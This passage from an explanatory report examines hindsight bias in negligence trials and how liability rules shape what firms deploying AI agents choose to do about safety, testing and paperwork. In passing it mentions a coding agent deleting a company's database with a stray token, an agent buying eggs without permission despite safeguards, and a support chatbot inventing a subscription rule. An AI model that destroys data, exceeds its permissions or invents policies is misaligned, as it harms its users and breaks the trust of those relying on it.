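Hastie and Viscusi, in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, reported a similar test of punitive damages with 277 members of the public and 95 American state judges. A federal safety agency had ordered a railroad to stop running trains over a section of track until it was improved. Some participants decided whether the order should stand. Others learned that the trains had legally kept running and that one had derailed and polluted a river, then decided whether the railroad should pay punitive damages. Among the public, 33% of the first group upheld the order, and 67% of the second group favored punitive damages. Among the judges, the figures were 15% and 25%, a difference that could be due to chance. Hastie and Viscusi concluded that judges would handle punitive damages better than juries.

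The law professor Richard Lempert obtained the study's materials and some unpublished figures. Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, showed that the public sample combined people who had been asked to decide as jurors with people who had been asked for their opinion as citizens:

| Participants | Against the railroad: foresight | Against the railroad: hindsight | Estimated chance of a serious accident: foresight | Estimated chance of a serious accident: hindsight |
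|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public, as jurors | 37% | 59% | 37% | 56% |
| Public, as citizens | 29% | 75% | 32% | 63% |
| Judges | 15% | 25% | 20% | 36% |

The mock jurors changed their verdicts much less than the headline figures suggest. Knowing about the accident raised the judges' estimates of its likelihood by 16 percentage points and the jurors' by 19. The judges differed mainly in thinking an accident less likely to begin with. Lempert points out that they were attending a law and economics programme, which may have attracted judges friendlier to business.

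Lempert's most serious criticism is that the two versions contained different facts. The foresight group read that most derailments do little harm and that a train often carried just one tank car of detergent, the cargo that could pollute the river. The hindsight group read neither fact and was told that the railroad had already been found negligent. Lempert accepts that hindsight bias is real, but these differences could have turned people against the railroad without it. The drawbridge experiment is better evidence because all participants heard the same testimony.

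*Juror Judgments in Civil Cases* (Hastie, Schkade and Payne, 1999) reports the public half of the study in more detail. The study also varied the amount of damage, and participants judged the railroad no more harshly when the accident cost $24 million than when it cost $240,000. Other research mostly finds that severity does matter. In one study that Peters cites, anaesthesiologists reviewed cases that had gone wrong, and ratings of the care as appropriate fell by 31% when they believed the injury was permanent. Railway's recovery of the data would reduce the damages, but given these mixed findings, it is hard to predict whether it would also make jurors more forgiving about PocketOS's token.

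### Professional judges

In 2016 Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan tested 84 German judges on a case of criminal negligence. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports that judges who knew harm had occurred considered it more foreseeable, and found negligence more often, than judges who read the same case without the outcome. The researchers' analysis indicated that the higher foreseeability ratings led to the harsher verdicts. The judges were 31 years old on average and had at most eight years of trial experience.

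Knowing the outcome changed the judges' ratings of how foreseeable the specific harm had been, but made no significant difference to their ratings of how foreseeable harm in general had been. This gives courts some reason to describe the harm fairly generally when they decide what was foreseeable. But Oeberst and Goeckenjan caution that judges who knew the outcome may have had it in mind when they answered the general question, while the others had to guess what the question meant.

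Studies of hindsight bias in American judges have had mixed results. In one that Wittlin describes, 900 state and federal judges were just as likely to approve a police search whether they judged it beforehand or afterwards. In another, federal magistrate judges who learned how an appeal had ended overestimated how well they would have predicted it. A deployer might face somewhat less hindsight bias from an English judge than from an American jury, but it could not rely on that.

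### How large the effect is

A 1991 review that combined the results of 122 studies described the average effect of hindsight bias as small, and a 2004 review of 95 studies described it as small to medium. Wittlin thinks these labels may mislead, because the 1991 review also estimated that hindsight bias could change the decisions of up to 7–27% of people judging an unfamiliar matter after a harm had happened.

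The effect on verdicts depends on how close the case is. In the drawbridge and railroad experiments, about a third of participants changed sides. In a study of a therapist whose patient became violent, 24% of people who knew about the violence found the therapist negligent, compared with 9% of those who didn't know the outcome, so most people in both groups sided with the therapist. Real juries usually reach the verdict that the majority favored on the first ballot, so a bias that moves a third of jurors could decide a close case without changing the result of an easy one.

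Recent studies have confirmed the effect on probability more consistently than the effect on blame. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczeń, 2022) reports ten experiments with 2,043 participants. In one, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers' lodgings. Participants who read that a flood then killed a worker and his two children thought a flood had been more likely, and the farmer more negligent, than participants who read that the river stayed low. But *The Detrimental Effect of Hindsight, Culpable Causation, and Gender Biases* (Dixon, 2025), a student thesis, found a different result in cases where one person is held responsible for another's crime. Knowing the outcome raised people's probability estimates without changing their judgments of negligence. A company answering for its agent is in a slightly similar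 position, so a replication would be useful.

Kneer and Skoczeń also found that the difference shrank a good deal when the same people judged both versions of a story. This suggests that, on reflection, people don't think the outcome should affect whether someone was negligent. Punishment was an exception. Participants wanted to punish the farmer more after a fatal flood, and changes in how they saw the risk and her negligence explained only about a third of the increase. A company could therefore convince jurors that the risk had been small and still find them inclined to award punitive damages.

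As of early December 2026, no known experiment had compared how people judge an AI agent's deployer with and without knowing the outcome. There is little research on public attitudes to AI-caused harm in general. Lima and Cha (2025) write in *Human Perceptions of AI-Caused Harm* that the debate over who should be liable has been largely theoretical.

### Mock jurors and real juries

Lempert also doubts that mock jurors behave like real jurors, an objection Vidmar raised to Viscusi's experiments. The railroad participants watched a 15-minute video and never deliberated, whereas real jurors may spend days hearing the defendant's lawyers reconstruct what the company knew beforehand. Real jurors also know that their verdict will have consequences, which may make them more careful. Even pretending to be a juror seems to have reduced the effect of knowing the outcome in the railroad study.

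These are good reasons to distrust the exact percentages, but less persuasive reasons to think the bias disappears. Oeberst and Goeckenjan point out that hindsight bias comes from careful causal reasoning rather than snap judgments. People look for an explanation of what happened, give weight to the facts that fit it and neglect the others. A longer trial gives them more material to build that explanation. An agent's log could make the bias worse because it shows every step from the mismatched credential to the deletion, and each step seems to lead naturally to the next.

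Peters raises a different objection, that hindsight bias may be offsetting other errors. Many injured people never sue, and jurors are often suspicious of those who do. Removing a bias that helps plaintiffs while keeping those that help defendants could make the legal system's results less accurate overall. This is a reasonable concern for legislators, but it doesn't help a careful company that lost its case because of hindsight.

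It is also possible that the foresight groups were the ones who got the probability wrong. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that people may underestimate dangers that have not yet happened. Lempert notes that estimates of the risk of launching a space shuttle in cold weather were probably far more accurate after *Challenger* exploded. Many companies may likewise have underestimated the risks of coding agents before April 2026. Even so, courts judge negligence by what a reasonable company would have believed at the time, and a reasonable belief can turn out to be wrong.

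### The human-review example

The invented figures for a company like PocketOS show how a changed probability can turn reasonable care into a breach. Reasonable care did not require the company to have a person review every change to its data, because the review would have cost $50,000 a year and saved only $3,200, by cutting the chance of a $4 million loss from 0.1% to 0.02%. Now suppose the agent deletes the database anyway, and jurors who have heard how it happened put the earlier chance at 2%. They still believe that a reviewer would have reduced it to 0.02%, since anyone who looked at that command would have stopped it:

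(2% − 0.02%) × $4 million = $79,200

The review now appears to save more than it costs, so leaving it out becomes a breach. Nothing about the company's decision has changed.

The result would change only if the jurors' estimate rose to about 1.3%, nearly thirteen times the true figure. None of the experiments produced an increase that large. In the railroad study, the average estimate of people acting as jurors rose by about half, but it started at 37%. Few people have an intuitive sense of the difference between 0.1% and 1.3%, so a juror who has just heard about the deletion might easily choose either.

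A much smaller error would change the verdict in a closer case. If the chance of a deletion was 0.2%, the company could reasonably have declined to spend $8,000 on restricting its credentials, because doing so would have prevented only $6,400 in expected losses. If jurors overestimated the chance by half, at 0.3%, they would put the expected losses at $9,600 and find a breach.

Outcome bias could lead to the same verdict even if jurors judge the probability correctly. A juror might accept the 0.1% probability and still feel that $50,000 was a small price compared with the $4 million the company lost. That comparison leaves probability out of the formula, and a plaintiff's lawyer would have reason to encourage it.

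### When an accident is evidence of what the company knew

Sanchirico argues that researchers have mistaken some sensible reasoning for bias. Jurors would be irrational to let an accident change their view of what they themselves would have predicted. But they have to judge what the defendant knew or should have known, and the defendant may have known more than the court can now find out. If so, the accident suggests that the danger was greater than it looked, and a company that understood its own product probably had some sign of that.

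Suppose a jury knows that a company estimated the yearly chance of a deletion before launch, but not what the estimate was. It could equally well have been 1% or 10%, and companies' estimates are accurate on average. Imagine 1,000 companies of each kind. In a year, about 10 of the companies with a 1% risk will have an accident, and so will about 100 of those with a 10% risk. Of the 110 companies that end up in court, 100 had estimated 10%. After an accident, then, the chance that this company's own estimate was 10% rises from 50% to about 91%:

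10% ÷ (10% + 1%) ≈ 91%

This changes whether the human review is worth its cost. If the review prevents four fifths of deletions, it saves $32,000 a year at a 1% risk, which is less than it costs, and $320,000 a year at a 10% risk, which is far more. A juror who began with no opinion would be right to think the company had probably been careless.

The result depends heavily on the starting assumption. If nine in ten companies had estimated a 1% risk and the rest 10%, an accident would raise the chance that this company had estimated 10% from 10% to only about 53%. The inference also requires that the defendant was in a position to know the risk. It is therefore stronger against a developer that had tested its model for months than against PocketOS, whose founder wrote that he had no idea the token could destroy storage.

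Sanchirico applies this reasoning to the drawbridge. The city had built the bridge and operated it for months, so participants may have assumed that the city knew more about the danger than the witnesses had told them. Some of the 33-point difference between foresight and hindsight could therefore have been justified. He does not deny that hindsight bias exists, and nobody knows how much of the difference it explains. He adds that if jurors underuse the legitimate inference, hindsight bias might bring them closer to the right answer.

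A dated, specific risk estimate limits what a jury can infer from the accident, because it is direct evidence of what the company believed. Suppose the company produces an assessment saved three weeks before launch that puts the chance of an accident at 1%. Every company that believed 1% would have written that, but some that believed 10% might have written it too, to make the launch look safer. If one in 20 of the companies that believed 10% did so, the companies with an accident and "1%" on file would include 10 honest ones and 5 dishonest ones. The chance that this company really believed 10% would fall from 91% to 33%.

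If half of the companies that believed 10% would have written 1%, there would be 10 honest companies and 50 dishonest ones, and the chance that the company believed 10% would fall only to 83%. The document's value as evidence therefore depends on how hard it would have been to fake, so its edit history and the test results behind the number matter a lot.

Even if the jury accepts that the company honestly believed the risk was 1%, it could still find that the company should have known better, because a reasonable company would have run the test that would have shown 10%. But that finding would need evidence about the test, and the accident alone is weak evidence of what the test would have shown.

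Wittlin wants courts to treat outcomes openly as evidence, which judges would admit or exclude by weighing its value against the risk of bias. American courts have been inconsistent. In *Sherrod v. Berry* (1988), a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. A majority of the Seventh Circuit held that the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known it either. The dissenting judges thought this fact could help the jury decide how the driver had moved and whether to believe the officer. In a negligence case the judge can seldom hide the outcome, because the plaintiff has to prove damage. Wittlin adds that letting jurors draw conclusions from an outcome encourages defendants to produce better evidence of what they knew, which helps companies that kept good records.

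### Instructions and arguments

Simply warning jurors about hindsight bias is the easiest remedy and probably the weakest. It did not work in the drawbridge experiment, and earlier studies had also found that telling people about the bias does not reduce it. Expert testimony about the bias would give jurors a longer version of much the same warning. Kamin and Rachlinski suggest such testimony as a possibility but did not test it, and there is little reason to expect it to help much on its own.

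Knowing the outcome sways people less when they have to work out how else things might have gone. In one study that Wittlin describes, mock jurors judged an auditor who had called a company stable six months before it failed. They judged the auditor more favourably if they had first assessed the probability of two events that would have saved the company and suggested another of their own. The most successful versions of this method make people write the alternatives down or put probabilities on them. A judge could hardly set jurors a written exercise, but a verdict form might require them to list other possible outcomes before they answer the question about breach. It should ask for only a few, because people who struggle to think of many alternatives become more convinced that the real outcome was inevitable.

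Lawyers can supply the alternatives themselves. In an experiment by Merrie Jo Stallard and Debra Worthington, 29% of participants who did not know the outcome thought a board's decision was negligent, compared with 57% of those who did. The second figure fell to 37% when the defence lawyer's closing argument warned jurors that the plaintiff wanted to turn them into "Monday-morning quarterbacks". The city's lawyer in the drawbridge case made a similar appeal without success, so the method is not reliable.

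A risk assessment would help a deployer's lawyer more than a general appeal to jurors. If it listed 50 possible failures before launch and only one happened, the lawyer could show jurors the other 49 and ask which of them the company should have spent its money on. Jurors would then see the choice roughly as the person who approved the agent had seen it. But they would also see that the company had listed the failure that did happen, and the lawyer would need a good explanation of what the company did about it.

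### Expert evidence of the earlier probability

The most promising remedy in Kneer and Skoczeń's experiments was to have an expert state how likely the harm had been beforehand. Asking participants to estimate the probability before they learned the outcome, or to imagine other outcomes, helped only somewhat. Wittlin cites a related finding that people show no hindsight bias when they can easily calculate the earlier probability for themselves.

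Lempert expected something like this. He imagined a vaccine that doctors had given 20 million times, with one serious reaction in every 50,000 doses. A jury that knew those figures would have little room to exaggerate the risk. The same would be true for an agent that had completed millions of logged tasks with a known rate of wrongful deletions. Most deployers have no such record, especially for a new agent or an unusual set of permissions. At a trial, two experts would also present different numbers, whereas the experiment gave participants one undisputed figure.

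The experts may have hindsight bias too, since they usually know what happened before they form an opinion. Oeberst and Goeckenjan suggest giving an expert only the information the defendant had at the time. In an agent case, the lawyers could send an engineer the company's pre-launch file, including the red-team report and the list of permissions, and ask which precautions a careful company would have taken. If the engineer recommended tokens with narrower permissions without knowing about the deletion, that would be strong evidence for the plaintiff, but ten other recommendations with no mention of the tokens would help the defendant just as much. This would be hard to arrange for an accident as widely reported as the one at PocketOS.

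### Splitting the trial

A court can also divide the trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was careless before they hear about the plaintiff's injuries. Wittlin reports that during a period when the federal court in Chicago allowed this, defendants won about a third of the ordinary trials and more than half of the divided ones. Some of that difference may arise because dividing the trial also keeps sympathy for the injured out of the first stage. In a study with simulated juries, plaintiffs won less often when the trial was divided, but those who won received more money.

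Dividing the trial hides the size of the harm better than the fact that harm occurred. Jurors know that nobody sues over an agent that worked properly, and a plaintiff can hardly explain why a token was dangerous without mentioning what the agent did with it. In Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past*, a plaintiffs' lawyer objects to having to tell the story of the Buffalo flood without mentioning the ships or the ice. German law seems to rule out dividing the trial this way for criminal negligence, because the court has to decide whether the harm that occurred was foreseeable.

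### Standards fixed in advance

The remaining approach is to ask jurors a question they can answer without estimating a probability. Jeffrey Rachlinski, who helped design the drawbridge experiment, later proposed that courts accept compliance with reliable industry norms as a defence. If a standard barred coding agents from access to tokens that can delete live data, a jury would only have to decide whether the company had followed it. Whoever set the standard would have weighed the cost against the risk before anyone knew which company would have the accident.

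Peters objects that relying on custom in this way would favour defendants. He argues that courts should first try more even-handed changes, such as divided trials and better communication with jurors. His objection is particularly strong for AI agents, because few customs exist yet and the companies that would set them are the likely defendants.

Hindsight could also affect judgments under a fixed standard if the court used a version written after the deployment. Anyone drafting a standard for coding agents after the PocketOS deletion would probably include a rule about stray credentials. A company that deployed its agent in March 2026 should be judged by the guidance that existed then, and its lawyers would need a dated copy to show the jury what that guidance left out.

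## What the threat of liability gives firms reason to do

A company that expects jurors to judge it in hindsight can respond in advance by making its agent safer, which lowers the chance of an accident, or by preparing for court, which lowers the chance of having to pay for one. Economists study this choice by assuming that a firm minimizes its own expected costs. Real companies also care about their reputations and sometimes about other people, but the model shows what the threat of a lawsuit encourages them to do.

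### Care when courts are unpredictable

Let x be what a firm spends on care each year, p(x) the chance of harm after that spending, and L the size of the harm. Society bears both the spending and the harm, so the best level of care is the one that minimises

x + p(x) × L

The firm pays for the harm only if a court holds it liable. If the chance of that is q, the firm minimises

x + p(x) × q × L

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company uses an agent to schedule lift repairs in office buildings. Each year there is a 2% chance that the agent will postpone an urgent repair and people will be hurt, causing $10 million of harm. An engineer who checked the postponements would cost $60,000 and halve that chance. A second engineer would raise the total cost to $100,000 and lower the chance to 0.8%.

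| Care | Chance of harm | Cost to society | Cost to the firm if q is always 0.5 | Cost to the firm if q falls with care (0.9, 0.6, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No engineer | 2% | $200,000 | $100,000 | $180,000 |
| One engineer | 1% | $160,000 | $110,000 | $120,000 |
| Two engineers | 0.8% | $180,000 | $140,000 | $108,000 |

Hiring one engineer is best for society. If courts always recognised this, a company with one engineer would never be liable, so it would spend $60,000 on the engineer to avoid $200,000 in expected damages. But if the company has an even chance of escaping liability whatever it does, it hires nobody, because it expects to pay for only half of the harm it causes.

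In practice q is often low because many victims never sue. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, describes how OpenAI's experimental agent Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs, despite safeguards meant to stop it buying things without permission. Hardly anyone would hire a lawyer over $31, so a company whose agent makes thousands of mistakes of that size has little reason to fear lawsuits. It may still lose customers, as Cursor did when its support chatbot invented a rule that each subscription covered only one device and programmers cancelled in large numbers. But people who are harmed by an agent and aren't customers can't put that kind of pressure on the company.

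In the last column, the company has the opposite problem and takes more care than the danger justifies. Hiring the second engineer costs an extra $40,000 and prevents only $20,000 of expected harm, but it cuts the company's chance of losing in court from 60% to 10%, so the company hires both engineers.

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, worked out when each effect wins. The two economists followed it with an article, Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*. Their condition is easiest to follow in terms of spending on care. At the best level, one more dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. The firm saves only q of that dollar, so it loses 1 − q. But the dollar also lowers its chance of liability by some small amount, d, on expected harm of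 p × L. The firm therefore takes too little care if

1 − q > d × p × L

and too much if the right-hand side is larger. Suppose expected harm at the best level is $100,000 and q is 0.6. Another $1,000 of care then leaves the firm $400 worse off, unless it also cuts the chance of liability by at least 0.4 percentage points, which is worth $400.

Courts' errors therefore do not cancel out. Even if courts are as likely to demand too much care as too little, firms may still take more or less care than is best. They are more likely to take too much when a lot of expected harm remains after sensible precautions, and too little when the best precautions would remove nearly all of the risk. This is discouraging for agents, since some of the best controls, such as a token that cannot delete storage, do remove nearly all of the risk.

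The incentive to take too much care also depends on what harm a careless firm must pay for. If it pays only for the extra harm its carelessness caused, a firm just below the standard owes almost nothing, so it gains little by exceeding the standard. Calfee and Craswell show that firms then have only an incentive to take too little care. A court that looked closely at causation could have this effect. For example, the lift company would escape liability if it proved that no engineer would have spotted the postponement that led to the accident.

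The same analysis limits a common argument for punitive damages, that courts should double what careless firms pay if only half of them are ever made to pay. Calfee and Craswell find that this is right when firms pay only for the extra harm their carelessness causes. When firms pay for all the harm, the correct multiplier is smaller and can be below one, because they already have a reason to take too much care. A court would need to know a great deal about an industry to choose the right multiplier.

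Uncertainty also harms firms. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that this is why large, well-advised companies lobby for clear standards and will accept less favourable rules to get them. An AI company that asks for a definite list of precautions may therefore want predictability more than leniency.

### When hindsight makes negligence strict

Rachlinski has argued that a strong enough hindsight bias turns negligence into something close to strict liability. If every firm that causes harm loses in court, q is 1 at every level of care, and the firm's costs are the same as society's. The lift company would then hire one engineer, which is the right number. Holding a careful company liable every time would be unfair, but it would not distort the company's choice of how much care to take.

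A moderate hindsight bias is worse in this respect. Suppose it raised the three chances of liability from 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 to 1, 0.9 and 0.4. One engineer would cost the company a total of $150,000 and two would cost $132,000, so it would still hire too many. Many participants in the drawbridge experiment did not find the city negligent even though they knew about the flood, so jurors probably do not go as far as turning negligence into strict liability.

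Strict liability would also affect how much a company uses its agent. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, Shavell (1980) explains that drivers who must pay for every accident will drive only when a trip is worth more to them than the expected harm. If they pay only when careless, they can ignore that harm as long as they drive carefully. Suppose each extra job the agent does earns the company $5 and carries a one-in-a-million chance of a $10 million accident, an expected loss of $10. A careful company would run the job under negligence but not under strict liability.

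Weil applies this argument to AI, saying that a developer who took every available precaution is not negligent for deciding to release a dangerous model. Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless, and doubts that a jury would excuse a developer because nobody could have predicted or prevented what its model did. He is probably right about releasing a dangerous model, but it is hard to imagine jurors blaming an otherwise careful deployer for running its agent 10,000 times instead of 9,000.

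### Paying for paperwork instead of safety

Firms can spend money on defensive paperwork, meaning records that lower the chance of liability (q) without lowering the chance of harm (p). For example, the lift company could pay a consultant $30,000 to write an impressive risk assessment from a template without looking at how the agent schedules repairs.

Suppose that the company has an 80% chance of liability after an accident and the paperwork halves it. Courts cannot tell whether an engineer really checks the postponements, so hiring one makes no difference to q. The company's expected yearly costs are:

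- **Nothing:** 2% × 0.8 × $10 million = $160,000
- **One engineer:** $60,000 + 1% × 0.8 × $10 million = $140,000
- **Paperwork:** $30,000 + 2% × 0.4 × $10 million = $110,000
- **Both:** $90,000 + 1% × 0.4 × $10 million = $130,000

The company buys only the paperwork. This is the worst of the four choices for society because the paperwork costs money and prevents no harm. This choice costs society $230,000 a year, compared with $160,000 for the engineer.

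The paperwork also removes the company's financial reason to hire the engineer, because anything that reduces what the company expects to pay for accidents also reduces what it saves by preventing them. Without the paperwork, the engineer would cost $60,000 and save the company $80,000 in expected damages. Once the paperwork has halved the chance of liability, the engineer would save only $40,000.

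The result changes if courts give credit for different things:

| The company buys | Courts credit only the paperwork | Courts credit neither | Courts credit only the engineer (q falls to 0.2) | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $160,000 | $160,000 | $160,000 | $200,000 |
| One engineer | $140,000 | $140,000 | $80,000 | $160,000 |
| Paperwork | $110,000 | $190,000 | $190,000 | $230,000 |
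| Both | $130,000 | $170,000 | $110,000 | $190,000 |

In every column except the first, the company hires the engineer and skips the written assessment. This holds even when courts can't see the engineer's work, as long as they give the assessment no credit. If courts could verify the engineer's checks, they could give the assessment some credit and the company would still choose the engineer, who would cost it $80,000, compared with $110,000 for the assessment.

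The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general problem in 1991. When a job has several parts and an employer can measure only some of them, strong rewards for the measured parts draw effort away from the rest. If a school pays teachers by test scores, they may neglect what the test leaves out. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that it can be better to reward the measurable part weakly or not at all. The same result appears in the column where courts credit neither.

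A company that deploys agents can easily show a court that an assessment exists, that someone signed it and that it required approval for risky actions. It is much harder to show how closely a reviewer reads each request, or whether a red team really tried to break the system. If a jury gave full credit for the easy evidence, companies would learn to neglect careful review and serious testing. But if courts ignored all paperwork, they would also lose much of their evidence about careful companies. Courts would do better to ask for records that are hard to produce without doing the underlying work, such as logs of requests the reviewer refused.

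The example also understates the value of risk assessments, because it assumes that nobody learns anything from writing one. The $30,000 would be worth its cost to society if the work led staff to prevent at least 15% of accidents. A record can raise q as well as lower it, as with an unfixed red-team finding.

Strict liability does well in the table because paperwork about care doesn't help a firm escape it, but other kinds of spending can. Suppose the lift company could spend $30,000 on a system that keeps few logs, halving the chance that a victim can prove the agent caused the accident. Under strict liability, its expected costs would be $130,000 with this system and $160,000 with an engineer, so it would choose the weaker logs. Under a negligence rule that reliably cleared companies with an engineer, it would pay $60,000 for the engineer and have no reason to weaken its logs. *Precaution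 v. avoidance* likewise finds negligence superior when firms can invest both in taking care and in avoiding liability. The comparison depends on courts recognising real care, which they find difficult.

### Reasons not to test

Testing an agent can make it safer, but it also creates evidence. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the lift agent has a hidden fault. A faulty agent has a 10% chance each year of causing the $10 million accident and a sound one has none, so the overall chance is still 2% a year. A $20,000 red-team test would reveal the fault, and $100,000 of repairs would halve the risk. The company would keep using the agent either way.

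Testing is clearly worthwhile for society. It brings the expected cost down from $200,000 to $140,000:

$20,000 + 20% × ($100,000 + 5% × $10 million) = $140,000

Now suppose a victim has only a 30% chance of winning against a company that never tested, but a 90% chance against one that knew about the fault and kept running the agent. Without the test, the company expects to pay $60,000. With it, the company expects to pay

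$20,000 + 20% × ($100,000 + 5% × 0.9 × $10 million) = $130,000

The company is better off not knowing, even though it would have made the repairs. It would have even less reason to run the test if it could face punitive damages for disregarding a known danger.

Chemical manufacturers have faced this choice for decades. In *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (1997), the law professor Wendy Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce, and partly blamed tort law. A plaintiff with cancer has to produce scientific evidence that the manufacturer's chemical can cause it. If the manufacturer has done no research, usually nobody else has, so the claim fails. Wagner calls this "immunity for ignorance". A manufacturer that does the research may give future plaintiffs the evidence they need, and it cannot count on a court to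 accept that its testing was good enough.

The usual reply is that ignorance can be careless, because a company is judged by what it should have known. In the lift example, the company would test if skipping the test led to liability in more than 65% of accidents. Economic theory gives this reply some support. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, report that Shavell (1992), in *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, concluded that strict liability leads firms to learn as much as they should. Under negligence, the result depends on the details of the rule, including whether courts judge a firm's decision whether to investigate as well as its precautions. Louis Kaplow and Shavell argued that negligence can make firms investigate too much, because a firm that learns how to meet the standard escapes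 liability altogether.

Even strict liability requires plaintiffs to prove causation, and Wagner objects that Shavell assumed they could do so without the firm's research. She makes an exception for harm that appears immediately after exposure and for rare diseases that point to a particular substance, because causation is much easier to prove in those cases.

This exception covers many agent accidents. PocketOS could name the tool, the model and the token within a day, so a developer would have gained little by never testing for misuse of stray credentials. Testing an agent is also quick. A red team can learn a lot in weeks, whereas a full study of one chemical took roughly six to eight years when Wagner wrote.

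The reply is weaker when nobody can trace the harm. If an unknown agent breaks into a company's systems, the company may never learn which model the agent used. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it on their own computers. If the developer publishes them, victims of a later cyberattack would find it harder to prove that the attacker used that model than if the developer had kept it on its own servers and logged its use. This gives the developer a reason to publish the weights, even though doing so is riskier. Ramakrishnan thinks negligence is better than strict liability here, because a jury might find that publishing the weights was careless.

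Even when the cause is clear, the victim has to connect the missing test to the harm, as Adam Raine's parents must in their case against OpenAI. Some courts relax this requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. If courts applied this to missing tests, firms would gain much less from not knowing about faults. But the inference would be hard to justify for a very rare fault, because thorough testing could easily have missed it too.

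Firms can also learn from negligence law about dangers they had not thought of. The law professor Joshua Teitelbaum and his co-authors count this as an advantage over strict liability, because when courts set standards of care, they make the risks behind those standards more widely known. If a court ruled that a company should have restricted its agent's credentials, other deployers would learn to check their own agents' credentials.

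Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to learn whether its agent is dangerous. A company that doesn't know can buy cover at a price based on the average risk. If it tests the agent, it may discover that it belongs in a riskier group that pays more. Bajtelsmit and Thistle find that a cautious company may then prefer not to know, even if the information is free.

AI developers test far more than this reasoning alone would predict, because they want products that work and some worry about catastrophes. Ramakrishnan thinks it is equally unwise to treat them as purely selfish and to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers of dangerous products. A company can also keep testing but respond to liability in smaller ways that an outsider would find difficult to detect, such as giving testers a narrower task or describing the results more vaguely.

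### Harms a company cannot pay for

A plaintiff cannot collect more than a company and its insurers have. If the lift company had no insurance and only $3 million in assets, the engineer would still cost $60,000 but would save it at most $30,000 a year in expected damages, even under strict liability.

The same is true of the largest developers if the harm is large enough. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. The developer can choose among three safety programmes. The costs below assume that it always loses in court and pays damages until its assets run out.

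| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost | Society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would want the comprehensive programme, but the developer chooses the basic one. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better, because a developer can avoid ruin by showing that it took care. Its lawyers can then tell its executives that better testing offers some protection, an argument they could not make under strict liability.

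On his numbers, this works only up to a point, because a stricter standard would produce less safety than a moderate one. If courts reliably cleared any developer with the advanced programme, a developer would spend $50 million on it to avoid the $60 million expected cost of the basic one. But if courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would have to spend $200 million to avoid the same $60 million, so it would keep the basic programme and accept the risk of liability.

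Delay weakens deterrence even for companies that can pay. More than six years passed between the Autopilot crash in Key Largo and the verdict against Tesla. A company that discounts future costs at 10% a year would treat a $10 million award six years away as a cost of about $5.6 million today, unless the court added interest. With q at 0.8, the lift engineer would then save the company only about $45,000 a year, so it would no longer hire one. The managers who made the decision may also have left before the verdict.

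A long wait for judgment is especially dangerous when a company already expects to be ruined. Suppose a developer with $5 billion faces a claim for $20 billion that it will probably lose. It could rush out a new model with a 10% chance of earning $30 billion and a 90% chance of causing another $30 billion of harm. The launch would be very bad for society, but the company would lose little more if it failed and would be saved if it succeeded. Ramakrishnan calls this a "gamble for resurrection". Negligence law might restrain the developer a little, because reckless behaviour before the trial could turn the jury against it. A possible government bailout might not remove the temptation, since executives could still expect to lose their money and positions if the company failed. Although Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability, he concludes that the most powerful models also need rules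 that make developers investigate and reduce the risks before anyone is hurt.

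## What liability has done to safety in medicine, manufacturing and safety engineering

The economic models predict that the threat of liability can lead a company to take real care, produce defensive paperwork or avoid learning about dangers, depending on what courts notice and what victims can prove. Doctors and manufacturers have faced lawsuits long enough for researchers to check which of these happened. Engineers have spent decades writing formal safety documents, and an inquiry into a fatal air crash examined one in unusual detail.

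### Defensive medicine

Doctors practise defensive medicine when they order tests, or turn patients away, mainly to reduce their risk of being sued. In 2003 David Studdert and colleagues surveyed Pennsylvania doctors in six specialties that attract many claims, including obstetrics and neurosurgery. Of the 824 who replied, 93% said they practised defensively. Almost all of this group reported ordering extra tests, scans or referrals, which the researchers call assurance behaviour. Avoidance behaviour was also common. In the previous three years, 42% of respondents had restricted their practice, for example by giving up trauma surgery. Pew Charitable Trusts warned in *Two JAMA Studies Indicate Malpractice System May Hurt Americans' Access* (2005) that some patients might go without care as a result.

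The timing probably raised these figures. According to *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon*, several insurers had just left the state and the others had raised their premiums sharply. Doctors who wanted the law changed also had a reason to say it was distorting their work.

The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a way to measure what doctors do instead of what they say. American service members on active duty cannot sue for malpractice if military doctors treat them on a base, but they can sue if they go to a civilian hospital. Their families can sue in either place. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, therefore compared spending in this way:

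effect of immunity = (active-duty on base − active-duty off base) − (families on base − families off base)

The first bracket includes the effect of immunity and every other difference between military and civilian hospitals. The second includes only those other differences, so subtracting it leaves the effect of immunity. In an invented example, treating an active-duty patient costs $9,000 on base and $10,000 off base, while treating a family member costs $9,500 on base and $10,000 off base. The gap is $1,000 for active-duty patients and $500 for family members, so immunity accounts for the other $500. Frakes and Gruber also studied the closure of military hospitals on some bases, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue.

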